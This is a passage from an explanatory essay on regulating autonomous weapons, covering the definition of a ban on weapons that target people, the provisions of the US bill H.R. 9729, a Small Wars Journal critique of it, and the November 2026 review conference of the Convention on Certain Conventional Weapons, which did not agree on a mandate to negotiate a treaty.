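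A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also be easier to define than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Guns that shoot down missiles would fall outside it, and the Pentagon's directive already sets stricter rules for weapons that select people as targets than for some defensive systems. Vehicles are harder to classify. A weapon that attacks tanks will kill their crews, so a treaty would have to say whether it "targets people". Including such weapons would extend the ban to a large part of modern warfare, but excluding them would let an army program a weapon to attack every pickup truck on a road and claim that it was targeting only the trucks.

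Kels accepted that some weapon designs are wrong however people use them, so a partial ban is consistent with his views in principle. A ban on weapons that can't be aimed reliably would be close to his exception for weapons designed to target innocents, but a weapon may be unreliable without anyone intending it. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people goes well beyond that exception because it would also protect enemy soldiers who are fighting.

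H.R. 9729, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, is an American attempt to regulate without banning. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 17 July 2026 with support from both parties. As Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* summarizes it, the bill has these main provisions:

- Any use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems must remain subject to human command responsibility.
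- The Pentagon must identify the commanders or operators who are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending such force.
- Intentionally lethal uses require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".
- For five years after enactment, the military must verify targets against a second source that AI did not generate by itself.
- American missile defence is exempt, as are other defensive systems that intercept, deflect or engage incoming weapons.

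The word "or" in the third provision matters because, if oversight is enough, a person may only have to watch a weapon that chooses its own targets, and the bill would be much milder than its name suggests. The rule on verification could be stricter. A commander can check beforehand that enemy tanks are in an area, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a particular tank that the weapon finds half an hour later, unless the rule allows verification by type of target.

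The Small Wars Journal article is by Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. They worry that the military will turn the bill into a requirement for last-second approval, which an exhausted operator might give as a formality. They argue that the exemption for missile defence is already an acknowledgement that some threats move too fast for approval. They also cite a retired general's recollection that a soldier who identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets a pass mark against a test result, and neither figure is much of a guide to performance on a battlefield where the enemy is using smoke and decoys.

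Even so, the two Small Wars Journal contributors want the strictest human review for systems that select people or operate in populated areas. They would prohibit autonomous nuclear launch and any system whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. These positions are close to part of the ICRC's programme, although the contributors start from the opposite worry.

Kels noted in December 2012 that the Pentagon could, as a matter of strategy, hold its forces to tighter rules than the law of war required. The bill is also based on the premise that such restraint can be added to the law of war, but it would make some of that restraint a duty under American law, which the Pentagon couldn't drop when its strategy changed. The bill offers a choice between oversight, approval and a human in the loop, which is less clear than the rules he said soldiers need. It will lapse when the present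 Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The review conference of November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties agreed in 2019 that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. A group of government experts then worked on what new rules might contain, and on 4 September 2026 it adopted a report on its sessions since 2024. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the possibility in its subtitle that this was "Consensus Without Agreement", a fair worry about any text that every government has to accept.

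The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Travers (2026) in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, states were to discuss there what could become the basis of a future instrument. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

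The conference did not open treaty negotiations. In a statement on the last day, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counts thirteen years of UN talks without binding rules.

The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a negotiation that nearly all the others want. Supporters of a treaty could instead go to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, or negotiate among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did. They would probably get a stronger text that way, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would have the most reason to stay out.
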